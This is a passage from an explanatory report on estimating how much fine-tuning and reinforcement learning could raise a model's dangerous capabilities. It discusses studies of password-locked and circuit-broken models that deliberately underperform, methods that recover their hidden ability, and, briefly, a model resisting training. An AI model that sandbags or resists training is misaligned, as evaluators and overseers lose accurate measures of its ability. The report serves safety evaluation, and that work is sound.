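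Hofstätter and colleagues had also built a stronger lock by adding circuit breaking, which is further training that pushes the model's internal activity away from normal whenever the password is missing. When Le and colleagues built such a model, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, and grafting slightly lowered the score. The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within 4 points of the original model's. In a companion paper, the same three researchers (Tan and colleagues) fully restored the performance of models locked this way by feeding in the internal activity that the password had produced in an earlier run. A tester who relied on fine-tuning alone would have wrongly concluded that these models lacked the ability.

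Another comparison points almost the opposite way. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had made from two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy after each kind of elicitation:

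| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

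The last method, which is their own, compares the model's internal activity in an honest state and an underperforming state, picks out the components whose connections change most, and trains a small adjustment to those alone. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse on the password-locked models than writing the first few words of the model's answer, but it did well on the circuit-broken base model, where Le and colleagues' results suggest it would fail.

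The amount and type of training data may explain much of the disagreement. In their main experiments, which used models prompted to underperform, Niyigaba and colleagues trained on only four demonstrations. If the locked models got as few, that is far fewer than the hundreds Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions. The demonstrations also came from MMLU, whereas the knowledge hidden in the locked models was hazardous. More data helped in the main experiments. With four demonstrations, fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B averaged 77% on a science test, with a standard deviation of 32 points across five trials. With sixteen, they averaged 92%, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

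A tester who ran the four-demonstration version only once could easily have gotten a very bad result and taken it as evidence of low ability. Testers can avoid this mistake by repeating the training, trying several methods, and using the highest score that holds up on new questions. For the password-locked instruct model, they would then record about 50% instead of 18%.

### When a fine-tuned score is an upper limit

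Josh Clymer's essay for Redwood Research sets out when a developer could treat the score after task-specific fine-tuning as a limit on the ability a model withholds. This leaves aside whatever people might add to the model later. The argument has three premises:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance, so the model does better in training when it tries its best.
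3. Training removes behaviour that the signal penalises.

If all of these hold, the score after training should be close to the best the model will do in use.

**Underperformance has to appear in training.** Clymer imagines a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five chosen at random, and tests it on the rest. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training doesn't address the problem. Early evidence was reassuring. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one subject usually unlocked other subjects even when each had its own password.

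Taylor and colleagues tested a locked model that is a counterexample, because it underperformed only on the hacking exercises. A demonstration from a reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but didn't improve its hacking. Training it to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either, so a helpful-only model can still hide an ability. The other locked model underperformed on many tests, and training it on almost any one improved its scores on most of them.

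The safest course is to train on the tasks of concern themselves. Developers sometimes avoid this because the model may learn the skill during training, which makes it hard to tell what it could do before. This matters much less when the developer is worried about fine-tuning by outsiders, who could also teach the model the skill.

Demonstrations create another mismatch, because the model continues someone else's text in training but its own text in the test. If it behaves differently on its own text, the improvement may not carry over to the test. One remedy Clymer describes is to have people rewrite irregular stretches of the model's answers, so that the training data mixes both kinds of text.

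**The training signal has to favour good work.** If the demonstrations are worse than the model's best work, training on them can make it mediocre, as training on the Llama 7B answers did. Even expert demonstrations may suit a model badly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might lose a habit that works for it.

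Grading has similar problems. In one variation, Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded code based on another model's rating instead of whether it passed its tests. The locked model improved faster at first, but its code eventually got worse because the highest-rated answers were not always correct.

Clymer expects poor grading to matter most once models are well beyond human ability, because until then a person can spend a week judging something an agent did in five minutes. But the extra time helps little when nobody can see the outcome. A proposed laboratory procedure may look right to an expert and still fail, and testers can't safely carry out the most dangerous procedures to check.

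Ordinary models also learn poorly from a weak signal unless they have the right preparation. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines three settings in which feedback is limited or unreliable. Small Llama models made substantial progress only after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning; fine-tuning on final answers alone was not enough. The models that did best had also received additional initial training in the subject. A model that fails to improve under weak grading may therefore lack preparation rather than ability.

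When people can neither demonstrate a task nor grade it, the tester has to train the model on related tasks and hope that it also improves on the original one. It may not, as with the model that underperformed only at hacking, and here the tester cannot solve the problem by training on the task itself.

**Training has to remove the behaviour it penalises.** Clymer is optimistic on the grounds that "do not underperform" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", so a few examples should be enough to teach it. The results from training on a single demonstration fit this well. The circuit-broken models that barely responded to fine-tuning do not fit, because they barely improved even though their training data contained correct answers and penalised wrong ones.

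Underperformance may also survive fine-tuning if it is rare, because it then has little effect on the average training error. Developers may be unable to train some abilities directly. For example, a model might learn to work on a problem for a month by generalising from tasks that take days, even though its developer has no practical way to run month-long training tasks. A model might also resist such training.

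### How far the results carry over to ordinary models

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers added the lock by fine-tuning a finished model, and more fine-tuning may remove such a lock unusually easily. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from scratch, with the lock in place from the start, on a simple task of applying functions to numbers. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked after training, but still only a few demonstrations.

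Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from locked models than from models that underperform because of their own reasoning or goals. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they had just trained their models to do the hidden task well, which probably made that ability easier to recover than one a model has picked up in general training and never used. They consider their results less informative about innocent failures of elicitation, such as a poor prompt, than about deliberate hiding.

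With these reservations, a forecaster can use the recovery share to correct an ordinary model's score. If *L* is the score before fine-tuning, *F* the score after it, and *s* the share that the same training recovers on comparable locked models, then

estimated ceiling = *L* + (*F* − *L*) / *s*

The invented model from the first section scored 50 with its refusals removed, and its trigger was 60. Suppose fine-tuning raises its score to 56. If the method usually recovers 90% of a gap, the estimated ceiling is about 57, which is below the trigger. At 40% the estimate is 65, and at 19%, the most that fine-tuning recovered on Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model, it is about 82. The estimated ceiling is above the trigger whenever *s*, the share of the gap recovered, is below 60%.

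The formula treats all 6 points as recovered ability, so it overestimates the hidden ability if the training taught the model something new. It also fails when fine-tuning has no effect. *F* then equals *L*, and the estimated ceiling is 50 for any *s* above zero, whether the model has no hidden ability or has a lock that the training could not open.

A developer can get a more relevant value of *s* by using several different methods to lock copies of the model it is about to release, then having its own testers try to unlock them. Clymer recommends this variety because an unlocking method that works against many sorts of underperformance is more likely to work against one that nobody designed. But developers can lock only abilities they have already seen the model use, so the value of *s* they measure may be too high for an ability that no prompt has ever brought out. The password score also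 leaves out what a long period of training could add, such as the gains Z.ai got by training GLM-5.3 further. Estimating such gains requires a different kind of experiment.

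## Predicting the result of a large training run from smaller ones

Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on one hacking test by scaling up the training that follows the initial stage. Most testers can't afford a run of that size to see how dangerous a model becomes. They can instead train the model for a shorter time, record its score along the way, and extend the curve to estimate the score it would reach in a larger run.

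### Curves that level off

During fine-tuning, a test score often stops rising well before it reaches 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore used a saturating curve, which rises and then levels off:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*H* / *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R*(*C*) is the resulting score, and *R*₀ is the score at the start. The ceiling *A* is the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint *H* is the compute at which the score is halfway between *R*₀ and *A*. The steepness *B* sets how quickly the score climbs around the midpoint.

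Early results may say little about where the curve will level off. Suppose the invented model from the first section, which starts at 50 and has a trigger of 60, scores 53 after 250 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) and 55 after 500. At least three curves pass exactly through those points:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 65 | Ceiling of 59 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
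| 500 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 57 |
| 4,000 | 62 | 58.6 | 61 |
| 16,000 | 64.1 | 58.9 | 65 |

The curve without a ceiling adds 2 points each time the compute doubles. At 1,000 GPU-hours, all three curves are still within a point of each other, so a tester could not tell them apart with a 100-task test, which has a standard error of 5 points. But the model reaches the trigger after 2,000 GPU-hours if the ceiling is 65, after about 2,800 if there is no ceiling, and never if the ceiling is 59.

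### How far extrapolation has worked

Khatri and colleagues had much better data. They trained models on mathematics problems and kept 1,000 problems from the same collection for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each of these problems 16 times. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run, up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. In many smaller experiments, fits to the first 8,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 16,000. When they repeated one run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by at most 1.5 percentage points, and they adopted 2 points as the margin of error.

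These predictions extended to only two to three times the compute used for fitting. At a rental price of $4 per GPU-hour, the longest run would cost $400,000, which is within the seven-figure budget OpenAI imagined for its attacker. A tester would have to spend roughly $350,000 to $500,000 to forecast a million-dollar attack with a similar extrapolation.

The choice of curve also matters. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for initial training, to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. It predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the model levelled off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's estimate to 74%, while the saturating curve gave 64.5% from either starting point.

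A curve without a ceiling sometimes predicts a longer run better than one that levels off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run, one that levels off and one that adds the same number of points whenever compute doubles. Both usually fitted almost equally well. They then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off. The predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but less so for programming and planning. They may also be less reliable for a test of dangerous ability, because the tester's training tasks will rarely match it as well as one set of mathematics problems matches another.

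The ceiling also depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but eventually led to a higher score. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. An attacker with a better method than the tester's could therefore exceed the predicted ceiling, even if the prediction was accurate for the tester's method.

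Some training runs give almost no early sign that they will succeed. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write programs in an invented language based on an old puzzle game. The original model solved none of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers first rewarded it for each check that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every check. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every check. Then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Extrapolating from those 450 steps would have wrongly predicted failure.

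### Predicting from smaller models

Some abilities barely show in small models until they reach a certain size or have trained on enough data. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict this point in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that models fine-tuned on a task rise above chance at a smaller size or with less pretraining than prompted models do, and that more fine-tuning data moves the point earlier still.

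They measured a model's general ability by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text during initial training. For *D* fine-tuning examples, they estimated the loss *E* at which the ability first appears as

*E* = *a* × (log *D*)^*b* + *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* come from the data. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they set *D* to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

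Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four language tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true value. They then left out the strongest small versions to see how early the method would have worked. The method could predict the ability's appearance 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times ahead on the other two tests. They also forecast that models in the Llama 2 series would start to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

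The method uses fine-tuning to predict what a larger model will do without fine-tuning, whereas a safety tester wants to know how fine-tuning will change the model being tested. In principle, a tester could put that model's known loss into the formula and solve for the number of fine-tuning examples it would need to perform above chance. Snell and colleagues did not test this, and the formula gives only the point where performance starts to improve, not the level it will reach.

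*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* comes closer by fitting one law to both initial training and reinforcement learning. The paper tests the law by removing all the results for one model size, refitting it, and predicting the missing runs. The largest of the four models used for fitting had 680 million parameters, and the paper treats the prediction error at that size as the minimum to expect for models with 1 or 2 billion. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor fine-tuned, is more than a thousand times larger than the 680-million-parameter model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found estimates based on small models unreliable, though mainly for initial training. A short run on the model being assessed is probably a better guide than a long run on a much smaller one.

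### What repeated attempts can reveal

As the first section showed, repeated attempts before training can expose rare successes that reinforcement learning might make reliable.

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The average of this quantity over a set of tasks is pass@k, which depends on how success is spread across the tasks. Suppose a test has two tasks, which the model solves 50% and 1% of the time. With ten attempts, it will almost certainly solve the easy one and has a 9.6% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of about 55%. A tester who put the average success rate of 25.5% into the formula would get 95%. The error is larger when estimating how many attempts it takes to reach 75%. Using the average rate gives 5, but the true answer is 69, because nearly all the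 remaining improvement must come from the hard task.

OpenAI allowed for this kind of slowdown in its projection that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional hacking challenges. It fitted the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

to the model's results with fewer attempts. When α is below 1, each extra attempt adds less than an independent one would. If α were 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would count as only about 19. OpenAI describes α as a measure of how correlated the attempts are, since a model that fails once may keep making the same mistake. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same slowdown, though, and the formula can't separate the two. OpenAI calls the estimate naive, and if some of the challenges are completely beyond the model, the real number of attempts could be much higher.

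Whether needing 367 attempts would stop an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. OpenAI notes that a well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. Repeated attempts also do little for someone who can't recognise the right answer. When OpenAI had several copies of the model answer biology questions and took the most common answer, the score didn't improve.

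The 367-attempt projection could also help predict the effect of further training. If reinforcement learning can teach the model to reliably solve every task that it solves at least once in 367 attempts, further training might raise its first-attempt score to as much as 75%. Tasks that the model never solves will stay out of reach if reinforcement learning can do nothing more, but researchers especially disagree about whether it is limited in this way.

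### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning methods only make models succeed more often on problems they could already solve. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the first-attempt score from 26% to 42%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

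With so many attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck. To check this, the researchers read solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning throughout. They also found that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems, which suggests that the original model could have written them.

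A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) had a similar result. It used 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But an attacker would be more interested in harder tasks, at the edge of the model's ability.

ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on the other side. According to Khatri and colleagues, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and the model found ways of solving problems that were beyond its original abilities. Sun and colleagues note that the clearest gains were on letter puzzles that the original model did badly on. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training concentrates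 on answers that already work and may narrow the range of problems a model can solve, while longer training can widen it, which would make both sides right about different stages of training.

Both effects can also happen in a single ordinary run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable after the original model had failed them 256 times, while others stopped being solvable. The number of solvable problems can therefore fall even though the model has learned to solve new ones, which weakens Yue and colleagues' interpretation of falling pass@256 scores.

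Cheng and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the model, the training data and the test. In most of their comparisons, especially in mathematics, training raised the first-attempt score (pass@1) and lowered pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming test. The researchers also proved, for a simplified model of training, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k, so a rise in pass@1024 does not prove that the model has gained a new ability.

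Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment is harder to explain this way. If their model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, it failed all 12,800 times, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. Multiplying the odds of a right answer by 148, as in the first section's training example, would raise that rate to only about 3%, but their model reached nearly 100%.

### Getting past tasks that the model always fails

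In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why a common form of reinforcement learning can't work on a task that the model always fails. The method scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt earns zero reward, every score is also zero, so the training doesn't favor any attempt over the others.

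Partial credit is one way around this, which is why Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for passing individual checks. When they rewarded only complete successes from the start, the same model made no progress. Cai and colleagues used a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the original models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that the original could not, so the two sides agree on this point.

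Reinforcement learning has also succeeded on tasks that require a sequence of moves. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images failed the harder mazes even with 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns, though it still struggled with much longer ones.

For agents that use tools, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* found that the trained agent's lead over the original grew as both got more attempts, the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead with more attempts. One explanation for the growing lead is that an agent may have to combine several steps that the original model can do separately but almost never puts together. Breaking into a network also requires combining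 steps, so these results are more relevant to an attacker than results from mathematics questions with a single answer.

### Using pass@k as a ceiling

Suppose the invented model has a pass@256 of 55, below its trigger of 60. If Yue and colleagues are right about the kind of training an attacker would use, reinforcement learning should not take the model past the trigger. Its first-attempt score after training would probably be far below 55, since the models trained with the six methods they compared had first-attempt scores more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. If training can add abilities, 55 only measures what the model can already do with many attempts.

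The evidence supports using pass@k as a rough ceiling for short runs on questions with a single answer, where only correct results are rewarded. An attacker could instead use partial credit, worked solutions from a stronger model, longer runs or agent tasks, each of which has produced abilities beyond the measured limit. So although a high pass@k is a good reason to worry, a low one is weak evidence of safety.

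The limit is also imprecise for individual tasks. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Multiplying the odds by 148 would raise that to 78%, even if training only made existing successes more frequent. To check whether the limit holds for a particular model, a tester could pick tasks the model has always failed, train it on similar ones with partial credit or a few worked solutions, and see whether it starts to succeed at the original tasks.

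## Turning an estimate into a probability

Fine-tuning experiments produce scores, curves and multipliers, but a developer wants to know how likely a given actor is to take a model past the threshold. There are several ways to answer, though each leaves something out. Some testers give a confidence interval, and others use a word such as "unlikely". A developer can also ask forecasters for a probability, or build a statistical model that gives every uncertain quantity its own distribution.

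### Confidence intervals

Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous task 30 times and always fails. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 10%. An agent at that limit would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 30 attempts, which is not reassuring if the attacker can keep trying after a failure.

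Real tests often use similar numbers of runs. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes between 10 and 50 attempts at each hacking challenge. If the agent fails every attempt, the upper limit on its success rate is 26% after 10 attempts and 6% after 50.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but one broken tool can make all 30 fail. It also applies only to the version and scaffold the testers used. Fine-tuning produces a different version, and the 30 failures are only indirect evidence about it.

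The upper limit also doesn't give the probability that the model lacks the ability. To calculate that, the testers need a starting belief about how likely the ability is. Suppose they think the agent either succeeds 10% of the time or never succeeds. If they start with even odds, 30 failures lower the probability of the 10% rate to 4%. If they start 90% sure that the agent has the ability, perhaps because similar models do, the same failures lower that probability only to 28%.

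When every run fails, a forecaster may learn more from partial progress than from the success rate. In a talk called *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Google DeepMind's Mary Phuong described measuring how much help an agent needs to finish a task. A person might choose the best of several actions the agent proposes. Picking one of eight supplies at most three bits of information, since 2³ is 8. If the help needed falls from 30 bits to 12 over successive versions, a forecaster can extend that trend even though the success rate has stayed at zero. Phuong said there was very little work of this kind.

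### Forecasts in words

Google DeepMind's safety buffer depends on a forecast expressed in words, not numbers. If a model stays below the company's alert score, the company considers models unlikely to reach the critical level (its term for a capability threshold) before the next regular round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the alert score for help with cyberattacks, and the company found it "possible" that revisions in the next few months would reach the critical level. It began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. But "possible" could mean 5% or 60%, so people who agree on the word could still disagree about what to do.

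These forecasts are also about the developer's own next models. A thief or customer who fine-tunes the current model might have less skill than the developer but more interest in a particular dangerous task.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) addresses fine-tuning more directly. For each full assessment of a model, it tells staff to make "informal forecasts about the likelihood that further training and elicitation will improve test results" before the next round. A footnote says the forecasts should estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques may improve and how the model will do on the same tasks next time. Anthropic calls both open research questions and says it wants to improve the forecasts until it can rely on them to judge risk, which implies that it could not yet do so.

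The provision concerns whether scores will rise, which is easier to answer than whether they will rise past a threshold. Under a different part of the policy, Anthropic has to show that a model is unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in post-training techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. If it can't, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also allows some headroom in case someone steals the model or modifies it through the company's fine-tuning service, but admits that "estimating these future effects is very difficult given the state of research today".

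The policy therefore describes the actor and the period fairly well but expresses the probability in words rather than as a number. It also excludes surprising advances, which may account for most of the risk when the threshold is distant.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from the same period, says there is "a substantial probability" that the next model may need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires these stronger protections against theft and misuse once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons such as biological ones. The forecast is about a new model and doesn't estimate how much fine-tuning would add to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

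Although the forecast was vague, it influenced Anthropic's plans. In a later report on the safeguards, Anthropic explains that after the release it decided to add enhanced protections to its next, most advanced model, even if it had not established that they were necessary.

That model was Claude Opus 4, and the evidence on it was unclear. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. According to Anthropic's system card, people with only the internet scored 25% ± 13%, and people who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% ± 13%. The ratio of the two averages is 2.53. Anthropic's analysis put the acceptable limit for this ratio at 2.8 and significant additional risk at 5. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out that the model had passed the threshold, and released it with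 ASL-3 safeguards.

If the two averages were at opposite ends of their ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, although both averages are unlikely to be that far off at once. The ranges also don't include error from the marking scheme. The earlier card reported a ratio of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the ratio was 1.53 under an updated scheme.

No developer appears to have published a numerical probability that fine-tuning would push one of its models past a capability threshold. In both Claude cards, Anthropic briefly describes a probabilistic model it uses to estimate how far a gain in a trial would carry over to the real world. Anthropic has since replaced the version 2 policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the new version introduces Risk Reports, which assess a model's overall risk. These reports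 would be a natural place to publish such a probability.

### Asking forecasters

A developer can also ask people with good forecasting records for a date or a probability. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) included professional forecasts. Phuong said in a talk that the company had asked superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests, when leading models would reach certain critical capability levels. In late 2023, they generally expected models to reach these levels soon, some in 2025 or 2027.

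As of mid-2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the company's critical levels. But the model solved 11 of the 13 hacking challenges that the company had built for the 2024 paper, and *Gemini 2.5* describes that set as too easy to be informative. Success rates on AISI's tests of whether a model can copy itself rose similarly fast, from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

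This is not enough to score the 2025 forecasts, because they covered leading models from any developer and half the year was still to come. The levels in the forecasts may also not exactly match Google DeepMind's list of critical levels, which it published in May 2024, after the forecasters had answered. The 2027 dates have not arrived yet.

The forecasts also tracked progress from one new model to the next, and fine-tuning can raise scores faster than that. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Phuong reported that most of the company's scores rose by about 20% between the two. Her team then used better elicitation to gain roughly another 30% within a few weeks.

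Past forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts with the year's results. The median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 88%, and the actual figure was 81%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, forecasters underestimated progress by a larger margin. Many had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because of the scrutiny that would follow, so their forecasts depended partly on what they thought companies would publish, as well as on what they thought models could do.

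*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of a large tournament on existential risks, also found that AI progressed faster on benchmarks than participants expected. But forecasters have also overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before a randomised trial with novices. Most expected language models to help the novices more than they did. The median forecast was also too high for novices who had only the internet: 12% were expected to succeed at three core laboratory tasks, and 7% did.

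A few surveys suggest that people may underestimate how fast scores rise and overestimate how much the scores mean in practice, though so few surveys can't establish a general rule. Forecasting the danger from a fine-tuned model requires both judgements, and the two errors would not necessarily cancel out.

Forecasters who appear to disagree about the answer may have understood the question differently. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) used a definition of a threefold acceleration of AI progress that METR had carefully worked out with experts, but some participants still seem to have interpreted it differently. "Fine-tuning takes the model past the threshold" is at least as open to interpretation unless the question names the actor, the budget, the period and the test. A published median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the existential risk tournament,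 superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while domain experts gave 9%.

### A model with explicit distributions

A forecaster can also write down a distribution for each uncertain quantity and calculate the probability that the model crosses the threshold. The example below has invented inputs. It uses the compute-equivalent gain from the comparison of published improvements. A threshold is "10 times away" if the model would have needed 10 times as much training compute to reach it without fine-tuning.

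Suppose the forecaster thinks an actor's best fine-tuning run is as likely to be worth more than 5 times the compute as less, and has a 10% chance of being worth more than 20 times. Because gains multiply, a common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gain follows a bell curve. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the spread. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(20/5) / 1.28 ≈ 1.08.
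2. Measure how far the threshold is above the median, in standard deviations. For a threshold 10 times away, this is ln(10/5) / 1.08 ≈ 0.64.
3. Look up the share of a bell curve more than 0.64 standard deviations above its median. It is 26%.

For a threshold 40 times away, the second step gives ln(40/5) / 1.08 ≈ 1.92 and the probability is 2.7%. Now suppose a colleague accepts the median of 5 but thinks the 90th percentile should be 50. The standard deviation becomes ln(50/5) / 1.28 ≈ 1.80, and the results change as follows:

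| 90th percentile of the gain | Threshold 5 times away | 10 times away | 40 times away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 50% | 26% | 2.7% |
| 50 times | 50% | 35% | 12% |

The wider spread doesn't change the probability of crossing a threshold at the median, since half the distribution is above it in either case. It raises the probability by about a third for the threshold 10 times away and more than quadruples it for the one 40 times away. Only an unusually large gain can reach a distant threshold, so the probability of crossing one depends almost entirely on how common such gains are. The forecaster and the colleague could therefore agree about every ordinary result and still differ by a factor of more than four on the threshold 40 times away.

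The distance to the threshold is uncertain too, because testers may have mismeasured the present score or put the threshold in the wrong place. If the distance has its own lognormal distribution, independent of the gain, the two variances add on the log scale. Suppose the median distance is 40, with a 10% chance that the true distance is 80 or more and, by symmetry, a 10% chance that it is 20 or less. With the narrower distribution for the gain, the probability of a crossing rises from 2.7% to 4.3%. For a threshold whose median distance is 10, the same relative uncertainty raises the probability only from 26% to 28%.

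### Weak data for large gains

A forecaster would need about 110 comparable cases to be 95% sure of seeing at least one event that happens 2.7% of the time. There are far fewer published gains from fine-tuning, and they come from different models, tests and budgets. In effect, the forecaster chooses a curve based on results from the middle of the distribution, then uses that curve to estimate how likely the extremes are.

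The lognormal may be the wrong curve. The same fine-tuning run, which turned PaLM into Minerva, was worth about 5 times the compute on one mathematics test and an estimated 1,700 times on another. That looks less like one bell curve than like two kinds of task. Suppose the forecaster gives a 5% chance that a dangerous task is of the second kind, where fine-tuning would easily exceed a factor of 40, and otherwise keeps the narrower distribution. The probability for the distant threshold becomes

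0.95 × 2.7% + 5% ≈ 7.6%

About two thirds of that comes from the 5%, which is a guess.

Selective reporting makes large gains look more common in published results than they are. However, the largest gains may be missing from those results because few researchers have spent heavily on training a model for a dangerous task. A lognormal distribution also has no upper limit, although the gain on a fixed model does. If gains level off during a training run, the plateau can provide an upper limit, but only for the method used in that run.

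### Shared errors and late warnings

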